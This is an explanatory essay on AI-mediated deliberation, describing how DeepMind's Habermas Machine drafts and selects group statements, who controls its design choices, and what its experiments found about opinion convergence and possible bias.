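# AI-mediated deliberation and authority over the design of the mediator

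## What is an AI mediator, and what does its designer decide?

An AI mediator is a system that takes in the views of a group and returns summaries, maps or draft statements on the group's behalf. Suppose a town council asks five residents whether the country should lower the voting age to 16. Each writes a short paragraph giving a position and some reasons, without meeting the others or reading their paragraphs. The system then returns one statement in the name of all five, perhaps that 16-year-olds have a stake in public decisions but that schools should teach more about politics before the voting age changes. The residents criticise the draft, the system revises it, and the council receives the revision as the view of the group.

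*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure of this kind, with the voting age as its sample question. The procedure is used by the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind built, tested on groups of up to five people and reported in 2024. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist of how people reach understanding by talking.

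The five residents supplied the opinions and criticisms, but other people chose the question, trained the system and set the rule for choosing among the drafts. Long before software was involved, political scientists studying committees and their chairs asked how much such choices matter and who should make them.

### Deliberation, and why people want software for it

Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before they decide, and may change their minds. One way to organise it is a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear experts, discuss an issue over several sessions and make recommendations. Ireland established a well-known one in 2016.

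In meetings like these, a facilitator keeps the conversation moving and makes sure quiet members get time to speak. A mediator has the narrower job of finding terms that opposed people can accept, often by talking to each side separately. The Habermas Machine only mediates, and it does so entirely by caucus mediation, in which each participant communicates privately with the mediator and not with the others. Tessler and colleagues say that people may write more frankly when nobody is watching, but that strangers who never talk have little chance to build trust or empathy. In a pure caucus, the mediator is also each resident's only source for what the other four think.

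Software is appealing as a mediator mostly because it could save time and include more people. In the early 2000s the United States began to reconsider how it allocated donor kidneys, because the existing rules seemed unfair to some patients. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in public consultations, and the new formula, which weighs ten variables, was widely praised, but the process took twenty years. Focus groups and polls are quicker, but a focus group is too small to represent the public, and a poll allows no discussion and its results can depend on how a question is worded.

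James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, gave this difficulty its standard formulation as a trilemma between three democratic goals: political equality, so that everyone's voice counts the same; participation by as many people as possible; and deliberation, in which people think the matter through together. Arrangements that achieve two of these goals tend to fall short on the third. A mass vote counts everyone equally and lets everyone take part, but involves little deliberation. An online forum lets large numbers of people argue, but organised interests can dominate it. Fishkin's deliberative polls, which give participants balanced briefing materials and time to discuss them, do well on equality and deliberation but are hard to run for very large groups.

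It is still an open question whether an AI mediator can avoid the trilemma. No human mediator could read a thousand paragraphs and draft a fair common statement, and a machine can at least produce one. But Tessler and colleagues concede that a system that seeks the approval of a very large group may settle on short, bland text, and that checking a statement against a thousand opinions is still hard. They propose splitting a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, merging the tables in clusters of ten and then merging the clusters. People could then inspect the statements at every level. The proposal still needs testing, and it adds new decisions for somebody to make, such as who sits at which table.

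### A few technical terms

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write, summarise and answer questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples to adapt the model to a particular task. The Habermas Machine contains two fine-tuned language models, one that drafts statements and one that predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft. A prompt is the written instruction a person gives a model when using it, such as "summarise these five opinions in one paragraph". Changing a prompt takes a minute, while fine-tuning takes data, money and expertise, so the choice of method affects who can control the model's behaviour.

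An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It lets a computer treat "lower the age to 16" and "let sixteen-year-olds vote" as similar although they share few words. Clustering sorts texts into groups with similar embeddings. It can also use votes. Polis, an opinion-mapping tool for large crowds, groups people who voted alike on one another's comments. The resulting groups depend partly on someone's decision about how many groups to allow, or how close two items must be to belong together.

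### The decisions, and who holds them

Four parties take part in an AI-mediated consultation. The designer trains the mediator, writes its prompts or sets its objective and rules. The operator runs the mediator during the consultation, and may adjust prompts, moderate contributions and arrange the display. The convener calls the consultation, sets the question and receives the result. The participants contribute opinions, and in many systems also criticise drafts and vote on them.

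Together, the first three make at least nine decisions, normally before the participants join. The right-hand column below shows who usually makes each one. These assignments are based on what the roles involve, and actual consultations depart from them.

| Decision | Example from the voting-age case | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" or "How should young people have a say?" | Convener |
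| Who takes part | Five adult voters, or a group with two 16-year-olds in it | Convener |
| The information supplied | A briefing on turnout among young voters, or no briefing | Convener, with the operator |
| The model and its training data | A model that learned from the ratings of British adults | Designer |
| The objective | Wording that all five can accept, or an exact account of where they differ | Designer |
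| The candidate statements | Thirty-two drafts, none of which would keep the age at 18 | Designer, or the operator through a prompt |
| The aggregation rule | The draft with the best average score, or the one that the unhappiest resident minds least | Designer |
| What is displayed | The winning statement alone, or with a note of dissent | Operator |
| When the process stops | After one round of criticism, or when the residents are content | Designer or operator |

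Candidate statements are the drafts from which the mediator or the group selects, and the aggregation rule turns individual rankings or scores into one choice. Suppose the residents would score draft P at 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 out of 7, and would all score draft Q at 5. A rule that maximises the average score picks P, which averages 5.8 against Q's 5, while a rule that maximises the lowest score picks Q. Both rules are reasonable, but they reflect different ideas of fairness. Google DeepMind researchers explored both kinds in 2022, in a forerunner of the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues point out that scoring encourages people to exaggerate, and that combining scores requires assuming one person's 5 means the same as another's. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead.

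The choice of training data is less visible. The Habermas Machine learned from 2,110 people in the United Kingdom recruited through a crowd-sourcing platform. The sample resembled the population reasonably well, except that it had too few people over 65. Tessler and colleagues report that the system did equally well with a demographically representative sample, but they still want tests on particular subgroups. In the example, if the model predicts a retired resident's preferences less accurately than a student's, the ranking counted for the retired resident is more likely to be wrong, and the aggregation rule will not detect this.

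One organisation can hold several roles. In the Habermas Machine experiments, one research team designed the system, ran it and chose the questions. Several organisations can also share the role of designer. When a council builds a mediator by writing prompts for a commercial chatbot, it does part of the design work and the company that trained the chatbot does the rest. The company may never learn that the consultation took place.

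### Procedural power and agenda power

None of these people need cast a vote. Does it make sense, then, to say that they have power over the result?

Around 1960, a common approach in American political science would have suggested that the designer of a mediator has very little power. Robert Dahl, who studied the government of New Haven, Connecticut, measured a person's influence by how often they got an important policy started or blocked someone else's, and the designer does neither. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied in *Two Faces of Power* that this test measures only one kind of power. A person may also have power by sustaining values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues from coming up, and when this works best, no particular decision shows evidence of it. In one of Dahl's own cases, a citizens' commission in New Haven had never vetoed a proposal from the mayor, which Dahl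 took as evidence that the commission was weak. Bachrach and Baratz argued that it might as plausibly mean the mayor never proposed anything the commission would dislike.

They added that people who dominate in this way may not know it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. The remark applies well to software, where an engineer who accepts a default setting may influence a debate about the voting age without having any view on it.

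The broad term for this influence is procedural power, which means shaping an outcome by setting the rules, options or summaries of a process without voting in it. One part of it is agenda power, the power to decide which questions and options the group considers, and in what order. Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, warns against reading "agenda" only as a menu of final choices, since it also covers what people regard as a public matter. He quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He also recounts how Chauncey Depew, a senator from New York, slowed a constitutional amendment for the popular election of senators by tying it to federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. A draft group statement can also tie proposals together. If it combines votes at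 16 with civics lessons, a resident who wants only the first must accept or reject both.

The best-known demonstration that an agenda can determine an outcome is *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978), which describes how a large flying club chose which aircraft to keep. Discussion had narrowed the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members had strong and conflicting opinions about those. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine were members with preferences of their own, and they had a chance to shape the agenda. They arranged the decision as a sequence of votes, each of which divided the remaining fleets into sets and kept one set. The club ended up with the sort of fleet Plott and Levine wanted.

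A made-up club of nine shows how this can happen. Four members want small aircraft only, four want large aircraft only, and all eight have a mixed fleet as their second choice. The ninth prefers the mixed fleet. In a head-to-head vote, the mixed fleet beats either alternative by five to four. But if the chair first asks "mixed or uniform?" and everyone votes for the option that includes their favourite, uniform wins eight to one and the mixed fleet is out. If everyone's preferences stay the same but the chair first asks "small aircraft only, yes or no?", the answer is no by five to four. In the next vote, between mixed and large, the small-aircraft members back their second choice and mixed wins.

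The club might have chosen the same fleet anyway, so Plott and Levine also ran several series of experiments with voting groups. Their theory gave each member some probability of following one or another rule for choosing between sets, so members did not all have to vote alike. Plott and Levine concluded from the experiments that the club's decision was no accident, but they said nobody yet knew how wide the range of circumstances was in which an agenda has such force.

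The made-up club shows some limits on an agenda setter's influence. If five of the nine members had liked the mixed fleet best, it would have won under any order of votes. Voters can also limit that influence by looking ahead. Suppose the ninth member prefers large aircraft to small, and the small-aircraft members know it. They can see that "uniform" will end in large aircraft, so they can vote "mixed" at the start and carry it five to four. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, summarizes a body of theory in which an agenda setter is close to a dictator when everyone votes sincerely but much weaker when everyone votes strategically. It then argues that the theory had considered too few kinds of agenda, and that with the kinds legislatures use, the agenda setter regains influence even over strategic voters.

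To vote with foresight, however, members have to know something about one another. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up to the earlier experiments, notes that the effect was clear in groups whose members could hardly talk among themselves, but that it was unknown how widely it applied beyond them. Caucus mediation deliberately creates much the same condition. The parallel is only suggestive, because the committees in those experiments voted in stages, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine rank several statements at once. The order of votes therefore cannot steer them, though the choice of statements they rank still could. According to Tessler and colleagues, the 2024 system had no special mechanism to make its candidate statements diverse or representative; it only prevented duplicates.

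## How does the Habermas Machine write a group statement?

The Habermas Machine writes a batch of drafts, predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and keeps the draft that wins an election in which the predicted rankings count as votes. The members then rank a few of these winning drafts themselves, criticise the top-ranked one, and rank a set of revisions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the procedure in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). Their groups usually had five members, all adults living in the UK, who discussed three questions in a session and spent about 15 minutes on each.

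### From five opinions to four drafts

Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinion can be 10 to 200 words long, and the average was 65. DeepMind chose the question, the time limit and the length limits, but participants decide what to write. With five participants, the machine has an average of about 325 words from which to infer what they think and why.

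The generative model, one of the machine's two language models, receives a prompt containing the question and the five opinions. It writes 16 candidate statements independently of one another. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one prompt can yield many different drafts, though they may not differ in substance. The designer can change the number of candidates, and Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example in their 2026 paper.

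A draft may contain proposals that no participant made. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the discussion forum LessWrong that draws on the article's supplementary materials, describes a group that discussed compulsory voting. The winning statement was mostly against compulsion and suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which nobody in the group had brought up. A good human mediator might well do the same, but here the generative model can introduce a new option while participants cannot submit drafts of their own. In a later system, described in *Habermolt* (2026), they can do so through software agents. Each user's agent has access to everyone's opinions and can submit a statement of its own if an important position seems to be missing.

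The other language model is the personalised reward model, which predicts how much a particular participant would agree with a draft statement. It takes in the question, the participant's opinion and the draft, and returns a score. With five participants and 16 drafts, it produces 80 scores. Sorting each participant's 16 scores gives a predicted ranking, and the aggregation rule uses the five predicted rankings to select one winner. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences over statements, whereas some other tools ask for them directly.

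The machine normally repeats this process four times to give participants four winning statements to compare. It writes 64 drafts in total and eliminates 60 of them in simulated elections, without any human votes. In some experiments, the researchers replaced some of the four winners with statements from stripped-down versions of the machine. Participants rank the four statements and rate each one for its quality and for how strongly they endorse it. The same aggregation rule then picks a winner from their rankings. Participants can therefore overrule a bad prediction only if a better draft is among the final four.

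### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Both elections use the Schulze method, an aggregation rule named after its inventor, Markus Schulze. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists the Wikimedia Foundation, the Debian software project and the Pirate Party of Sweden among the organisations that have adopted it.

The method compares drafts two at a time, counting how many people rank each one above the other. A draft that beats every other draft wins.

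Sometimes no draft beats every other draft head to head. Suppose seven people vote on drafts P, Q and R. Three of them rank the drafts P, Q, R, two rank them Q, R, P, and two rank them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q by five to two, Q beats R by five to two, and R beats P by four to three, so the wins form a cycle. The Schulze method resolves this by counting indirect wins. P beats Q and Q beats R, which makes a chain from P to R, and a chain is as strong as its weakest link. Each link has five votes, so the chain has a strength of five. R's direct win over P has a strength of only four, so P places above R. P also places above Q, because its direct win has a strength of five and Q's only chain back to P runs through R, with a strength of four, so P wins the election. In general, a draft wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

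With five voters and three drafts, every circle of this kind ends in a tie, so the designer also needs a rule for breaking ties.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule that was independent of clones. Clones are a set of candidates that every voter ranks together, with no others in between. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing one of them doesn't change the chances of any candidate outside the set. Clones are unusual in ordinary elections, but a model that writes 16 drafts from a single prompt is likely to produce near-duplicates often.

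Suppose three residents favour votes at 16 with civics lessons, and two favour keeping the voting age at 18. If there is one draft for each position and everybody names a favourite, the draft for votes at 16 wins by three to two. But suppose the model writes three slightly different drafts for votes at 16, and each of the three supporters likes a different one best. Those drafts get one vote each, and the draft for keeping the age at 18 wins with two. Pairwise contests avoid this because each of the three drafts for votes at 16 still beats the rival draft by three to two.

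Under a points system, duplicates can have the opposite effect. Suppose three residents prefer draft B to draft A, two prefer A to B, and each resident's ranking gives a draft one point for every draft below it. B wins by three points to two. If the model then adds a copy of A, and everyone ranks the copy just below the original, A wins by seven points to six, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

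*Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) describes the Schulze method as one of very few rules that satisfy both independence of clones and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that a draft never loses because somebody ranked it higher. According to *habermas machine*, DeepMind also chose the method because it is fairly robust to strategic voting.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, call the protection against clones brittle because it applies only if every voter treats the drafts as clones. If one voter ranks another draft between two near-duplicates, the guarantee no longer holds and the number of duplicates may affect the result. They also describe a case where the protection works as intended but the result is still bad. A model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority.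 If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins, no matter how rarely the model would write such a statement.

This second case seems to be an objection to majority rule more than to clone independence. The insulting statement wins every pairwise contest, so any rule that follows pairwise majorities would select it. Chooi and colleagues also object to the Schulze method because it can override a minority for the sake of a very small majority. DeepMind chose the rule. Participants only fill in the ballots, and in the simulated elections the reward model fills those in for them.

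### Criticism and revision

Each participant then writes a private critique of the winning statement. A resident might complain that the draft on the voting age makes civics lessons a condition, when she had only called them a good idea. The generative model writes new drafts based on all the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner. The reward model makes new predictions, now using each person's critique as well as their opinion. Simulated elections produce another shortlist, the participants rank it, and the Schulze method picks a revised winner. Finally, each participant says whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

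The critiques are the participants' best chance to affect the wording, and the experiments in the next section suggest that the revisions reflect them. But participants cannot see one another's critiques or edit the text, and they cannot ask for another round, because DeepMind fixed the number in advance. In the last question, participants choose between two statements and cannot reject both, although they can record their disagreement in their ratings. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the statements.

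### What the two models learned, and from whom

Both models are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The generative model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the reward model has 1.4 billion. The training data came from groups of people who did much the same task as the later participants. They wrote opinions, then rated and ranked statements written by the version of the system that existed at the time.

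The generative model learned from those of its own statements that British volunteers had rated highly for quality. According to *habermas machine*, a statement needed an average rating above 5 on a 7-point scale to qualify, and the team repeated the cycle of writing, rating and retraining three times with new participants.

The reward model learned from rankings. A ranking of four statements contains six comparisons between pairs, and the team fitted a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to comparisons of this kind. If the reward model gives statements A and B the scores a and b for some participant, the formula puts the probability that this person ranks A above B at

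1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two statements with equal scores each have a 50 per cent predicted chance of being ranked above the other, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the rankings people gave. The quality ratings were an additional training signal, so the model's predictions of what a person would agree with are not wholly separate from what people consider well written.

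The *Science* article reports that 2,473 people supplied training data by discussing 1,630 questions in 578 groups, while the later paper gives the number of people as 2,110. On either count, the judgements of more than 2,000 people in 2023 affect every statement the machine writes for anyone else. Later participants can criticise a draft, but their criticism does not retrain the models.

DeepMind's researchers also controlled the questions. They wrote 175 seed questions and used examples from this list to prompt Chinchilla to generate 10,000 in the same style. They kept about 5,500 after checking for safety, ethics, clarity and the potential to start a varied discussion. The questions asked for a yes or a no, as in "Should we lower the voting age to 16?", which leaves out more open ones about how young people should have a say. The vetting aimed to avoid questions likely to provoke offensive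 comments, but many contentious ones remained, including some on Brexit and asylum. Participants influenced the choice indirectly in one case, an online citizens' assembly in 2023, for which the team picked nine questions on topics that people in the training sample had rated as highly important.

### From scores to rankings

The machine grew out of an earlier DeepMind system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). That system also had a version of Chinchilla write 16 drafts and a reward model predict how each participant would react, but it had no critique round and chose among the drafts differently. The reward model had learned from ratings of agreement on a 7-point scale, and the system used its output as a measure of how satisfied each person would be. A social welfare function, a formula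 from economics, combined these scores into one number for the group, and the system chose the draft with the highest number.

The formula has a dial. If u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of n participants, the welfare of the group is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

where α sets how much the system cares about inequality. When α is 0, the formula is a plain average, and as α grows without limit, only the unhappiest person counts. These two rules picked different winners in the earlier example, where five residents scored one draft at 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 and the other at 5 throughout. At α = 1 the formula above breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place. The divisive draft then gets 4.7 and loses. Economists call the two ends of the scale utilitarian and Rawlsian, the latter after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off.

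Bakker and colleagues trained the system across a range of values of α, so that whoever used it could choose one later. In their main tests they used the plain average. A separate experiment comparing the welfare functions found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the agreement of the most dissenting member. One possible reason is that α matters only when the batch of 16 contains drafts that divide the group as in the example. In about half of the rounds in their main evaluation, the participants all started on the same side of the question.

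The paper includes an example that the team chose at random from statements on questions that had divided a group. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant said yes, one thought the limits were mainly fine, and one accepted the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The resulting statement said that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter near places such as schools, and that people needed more education about the effects of driving too fast. None of the three had asked for education, and the statement left out the request for lower limits in built-up areas.

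Still, the system did use what people wrote. In some rounds the researchers left one or two opinions out of the prompt without telling participants. The people whose opinions were left out agreed with the statement about half a point less than the others did on the 7-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that scores were comparable between people. The 2024 system drops that assumption by using rankings, but rankings don't record how strongly anyone feels. In the example with the two drafts, four residents rank the divisive draft first and one ranks it second, so it wins by four to one under the Schulze method, whether the fifth resident finds it mildly disappointing or intolerable. A designer who sets α has to decide openly how much the unhappiest person counts. The Schulze method has no such setting, but choosing it still favours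 the majority.

The rule is separate from the machine's two models, so a designer could replace it without retraining either one. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that a different rule could deliberately amplify minority voices.

### A version built from a chatbot, and what DeepMind released

Anyone with access to a commercial chatbot can partly imitate the Habermas Machine. The crudest way is to paste in five opinions and ask for a statement that everyone can accept, but this produces only one draft, so there is no election. A more faithful copy would ask the chatbot for many drafts, ask it to predict how each participant would rank them, and then run the Schulze method on the predictions. Tessler and colleagues think such a version is possible and would have both benefits and drawbacks.

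One drawback they point to is the quality of the predictions. In 2024 the team tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's most capable general models, on the reward model's job. According to *habermas machine*, the researchers asked Gemini to rank the statements as a given person would, and they also ranked the statements by the probability Gemini assigned to each text, given that person's opinion. With both methods Gemini did better than chance but clearly worse than the much smaller fine-tuned model, probably because the small model had learned from thousands of real rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and a current one may well do better.

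A prompted version also changes who the designer is. In DeepMind's machine, British volunteers supplied the standard for a good statement, and changing that standard means collecting new data. This need not be expensive. Bakker and colleagues put the total cost of the 2022 study at about £46,000, which is roughly the cost of paying 3,211 participants £15 each for an hour, so it can hardly include computing. With a chatbot, the company's training determines whatever the prompt leaves open. Chooi and colleagues cite evidence that language models seem to be more politically moderate before companies train them to be assistants than afterwards, and suggest that the earlier models may write more neutral drafts.

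DeepMind made part of its system public. The questions and human feedback it used for training and evaluation are on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and in the research archive Zenodo. The seed questions are in the supplementary materials of the *Science* article. Outsiders can therefore see which questions the training groups discussed, check how people ranked the statements, and train a new reward model on the same rankings. The article's list of released materials does not include the weights (the parameters) of the two trained models. Without them, outsiders cannot give the original machine a new set of opinions and see what it writes.

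## What did the Habermas Machine experiments find?

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of amateur human mediators by a modest margin, and their opinions were somewhat closer together after they used it. Nearly all the evidence comes from Google DeepMind itself, which collected it between January and August 2023. Tessler and colleagues registered the sample sizes, exclusion rules and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. They ran seven experiments, three of which shared a basic design.

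| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiments (three) | 1,692 people in 349 groups | First and revised statements; opinions before and after |
| Critique exclusion | 245 people in 50 groups | Revisions by a machine that received the critiques and by one that did not |
| Opinion exposure | 372 people in 75 groups | Opinions before and after reading one another's paragraphs, with no mediator |
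| Human mediator | 439 people in 75 groups | One statement by the machine and one by a person |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 people | Opinions before and after, on the same nine questions for every group |

The figure most often cited for the study, 5,734 participants, is the total for the whole project, and each result in the table comes from fewer people. Only the 200 members of the citizens' assembly were a representative sample. The others came from a crowdsourcing platform. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, wrongly describes all 5,734 as a representative sample of UK residents.

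### The comparison with human mediators

Each group in this experiment had six members. The researchers picked one at random to act as mediator, trained that person to write group statements, and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The bonuses could raise a mediator's base pay by about half. In each of four rounds, the other five members compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine.

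Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest given that the human mediators were amateurs working for a few minutes.

The machine also benefited from its training and from having 16 drafts to choose from. Neither side had a critique round, so the experiment didn't test how well a person would revise a statement after hearing complaints. Professional mediators might also have done better. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not professionals, and they base their case for the machine mainly on speed and scale. The machine needed seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

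The result is harder to interpret because the machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, even though the researchers had refined their methods over several pilot tests to encourage people to write more. Length affected both rankings and ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after a statistical adjustment for length. But the researchers make that claim for the endorsement ratings, and the 56 per cent figure comes from rankings.

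Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, also rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's perspective, and less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. Yet in the one-page summary of their article, Tessler and colleagues list "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher. The closest support for that is the rating about the writer's own opinion, but a statement can summarise a group unfairly without revealing its writer's opinion.

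### Whether the critiques made a difference

In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the time.

Those figures could overstate the machine's performance, because the revision came last, after participants had worked on criticising the first version, and people tend to value things they have worked for. So the researchers ran the critique exclusion experiment. Everyone wrote critiques as usual and then ranked a new set of statements, some from a machine that had received the critiques and others from a machine that had not. Participants saw both kinds at the same point in the session and after the same effort. They ranked the statements informed by the critiques higher, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

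This is the best controlled of the experiments because it changes only one input. It is good evidence that the machine uses critiques in a way participants like, but it doesn't show whether the machine uses everyone's critiques equally.

### How far opinions moved

Participants rated their agreement with a position, such as "Taxes are too high", on each of a session's three questions, before the session and again at the end. The scale ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Tessler and colleagues turned the ratings into an index of group agreement, which is the gap between the shares of members on each side. The index is 60 points if 80 per cent agree and 20 per cent disagree, 0 if the group is evenly split and 100 if it is unanimous.

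The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main experiments, or about eight on average. In the first, the share of discussions with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. If a group of five is split three to two and one person joins the majority, the index rises from 20 to 60. One such change in every five discussions would therefore produce an average rise of eight points. The index counts only which side people are on, so it stays the same when somebody goes from agreeing strongly to agreeing somewhat.

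Participants' own accounts suggest something similar. In 30 per cent of rounds they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60 per cent they said it had not changed. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. Many people seem to have kept their opinion and thought the machine expressed it acceptably, perhaps better than they had in five minutes of writing.

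The researchers were looking for common ground, meaning propositions that a group accepts for the purpose of going on with a discussion, even if not everyone privately believes them. A resident can accept a statement on the voting age as a fair record of where the discussion ended without thinking it gives the right answer, and that would still count as success on the researchers' terms.

The opinion exposure experiment tested whether people's opinions would have shifted without mediation, once they saw what the others thought. Participants rated one another's paragraphs instead of group statements. The agreement index fell by half a point, well within chance, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant, so reading other people's opinions was evidently not enough to increase agreement.

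But this control left out the critique phase as well as the mediator. The mediated participants wrote a critique and then considered a revision, so they did more thinking and writing about each question, which could explain some of the convergence.

The control groups did not hold a conversation either. Their participants only read and rated paragraphs, although Tessler and colleagues say in their summary that they "directly exchanged views". None of the seven experiments compares the machine with five people simply talking. People who talk can change their minds without a mediator. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had American participants discuss a policy in groups of three by text chat, and opinions changed after the discussion in the groups that had no help from AI.

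The machine may not have been essential to the convergence either. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds that human mediators won, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged in much the same way. They suggest that caucus mediation itself may bring people together, whoever does the mediating. *habermas machine*, the LessWrong explainer, likewise concludes that the machine was slightly better than people at writing statements and about as good at bringing groups closer. The comparison needs some caution because it includes only the rounds in which the human mediator wrote something people liked.

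If a well-liked statement moves opinion regardless of who wrote it, then controlling the statement is a form of influence. One further result suggests that statements can move opinion. The more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected what the others in the group had thought at the start. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement allowed people to shift. But people who were already moving towards the others' view may have been readier to endorse a statement that expressed it.

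### Majorities and minorities

About 77 per cent of the rounds in the main experiments began with some disagreement. To find out whose views the group statements favoured, the researchers placed each participant's opinion and each group statement on a scale from yes to no. For every question, they computed embeddings of two opposing answers, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes" and its opposite, and measured where each text fell along the line between them.

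On a line with the minority's opinion at 0 and the majority's at 1, Tessler and colleagues found that first statements averaged 0.71 and revised statements 0.64, which gave the minority weights of 0.29 and 0.36. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, so the first statements gave them exactly their share and the revisions gave them more. The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority's opinion.

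The measure is rough, because a text's position on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with the rating its author had given, so it accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A line from yes to no also cannot represent conditions and reasons. If a resident accepts votes at 16 only with civics lessons, the machine could drop the lessons without moving the statement much along the line. The outside raters, who read the statements as prose, did not find that the machine's statements included the minority view better than the human mediators' did, although the statements they read had not been through a critique round.

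Participants' opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. This is compatible with generous weights for the minority. A statement at 0.64 is still on the majority's side of the midpoint, so a dissenter who moves far enough towards it changes sides, while a member of the majority can move all the way to it without changing sides.

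Tessler and colleagues also tested whether people had moved towards the majority only because many of the statements they saw favoured it. Groups that saw a larger proportion of such statements did not move further towards the majority (P = 0.37). The researchers inferred that the content of the statements mattered, rather than how many favoured the majority.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

For the last experiment, DeepMind worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. The foundation recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Tessler and colleagues compare this to the deliberation phase of an ordinary assembly, but the sessions had no expert witnesses or fact-gathering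 stage.

The main results held in the assembly, which had a more varied sample. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement within groups rose again. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also compare groups, and on five of the questions they found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
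|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The first two shifts are statistically strong. Tessler and colleagues call the evidence for the other three more marginal, and the analysis was exploratory, so those three shifts deserve less weight. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in the ratings could easily be due to chance.

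A minority position on asylum became a narrow majority position over three hours of software-mediated discussion, only part of which was about asylum. If a government had convened the assembly, that shift might have changed the assembly's advice. This raises the question of whether participants moved because they had thought the matter over or because the machine had a slant, especially since four of the five shifts, all except the one on national pride, went in a direction usually associated with the British left.

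The researchers had no comparison group that discussed the nine questions without the machine, though that would have been the most direct check. They relied on a statistical test instead.

### The test for bias in the model

For each discussion, Tessler and colleagues calculated what fraction of the machine's statements were closer to "agree" than the group's median opinion. For example, a group whose median opinion on asylum was lukewarm would get a high score if most of the statements it received were more favourable. They then checked whether groups with high scores had more members who moved towards "agree".

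The researchers found no significant relation. The slope was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07 (P = 0.152). If there were no relation, a slope at least this far from zero would still turn up about 15 per cent of the time. In the body of the article they say that this "argues against" the idea that bias in the model caused the shifts. In the summary they go further and say the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

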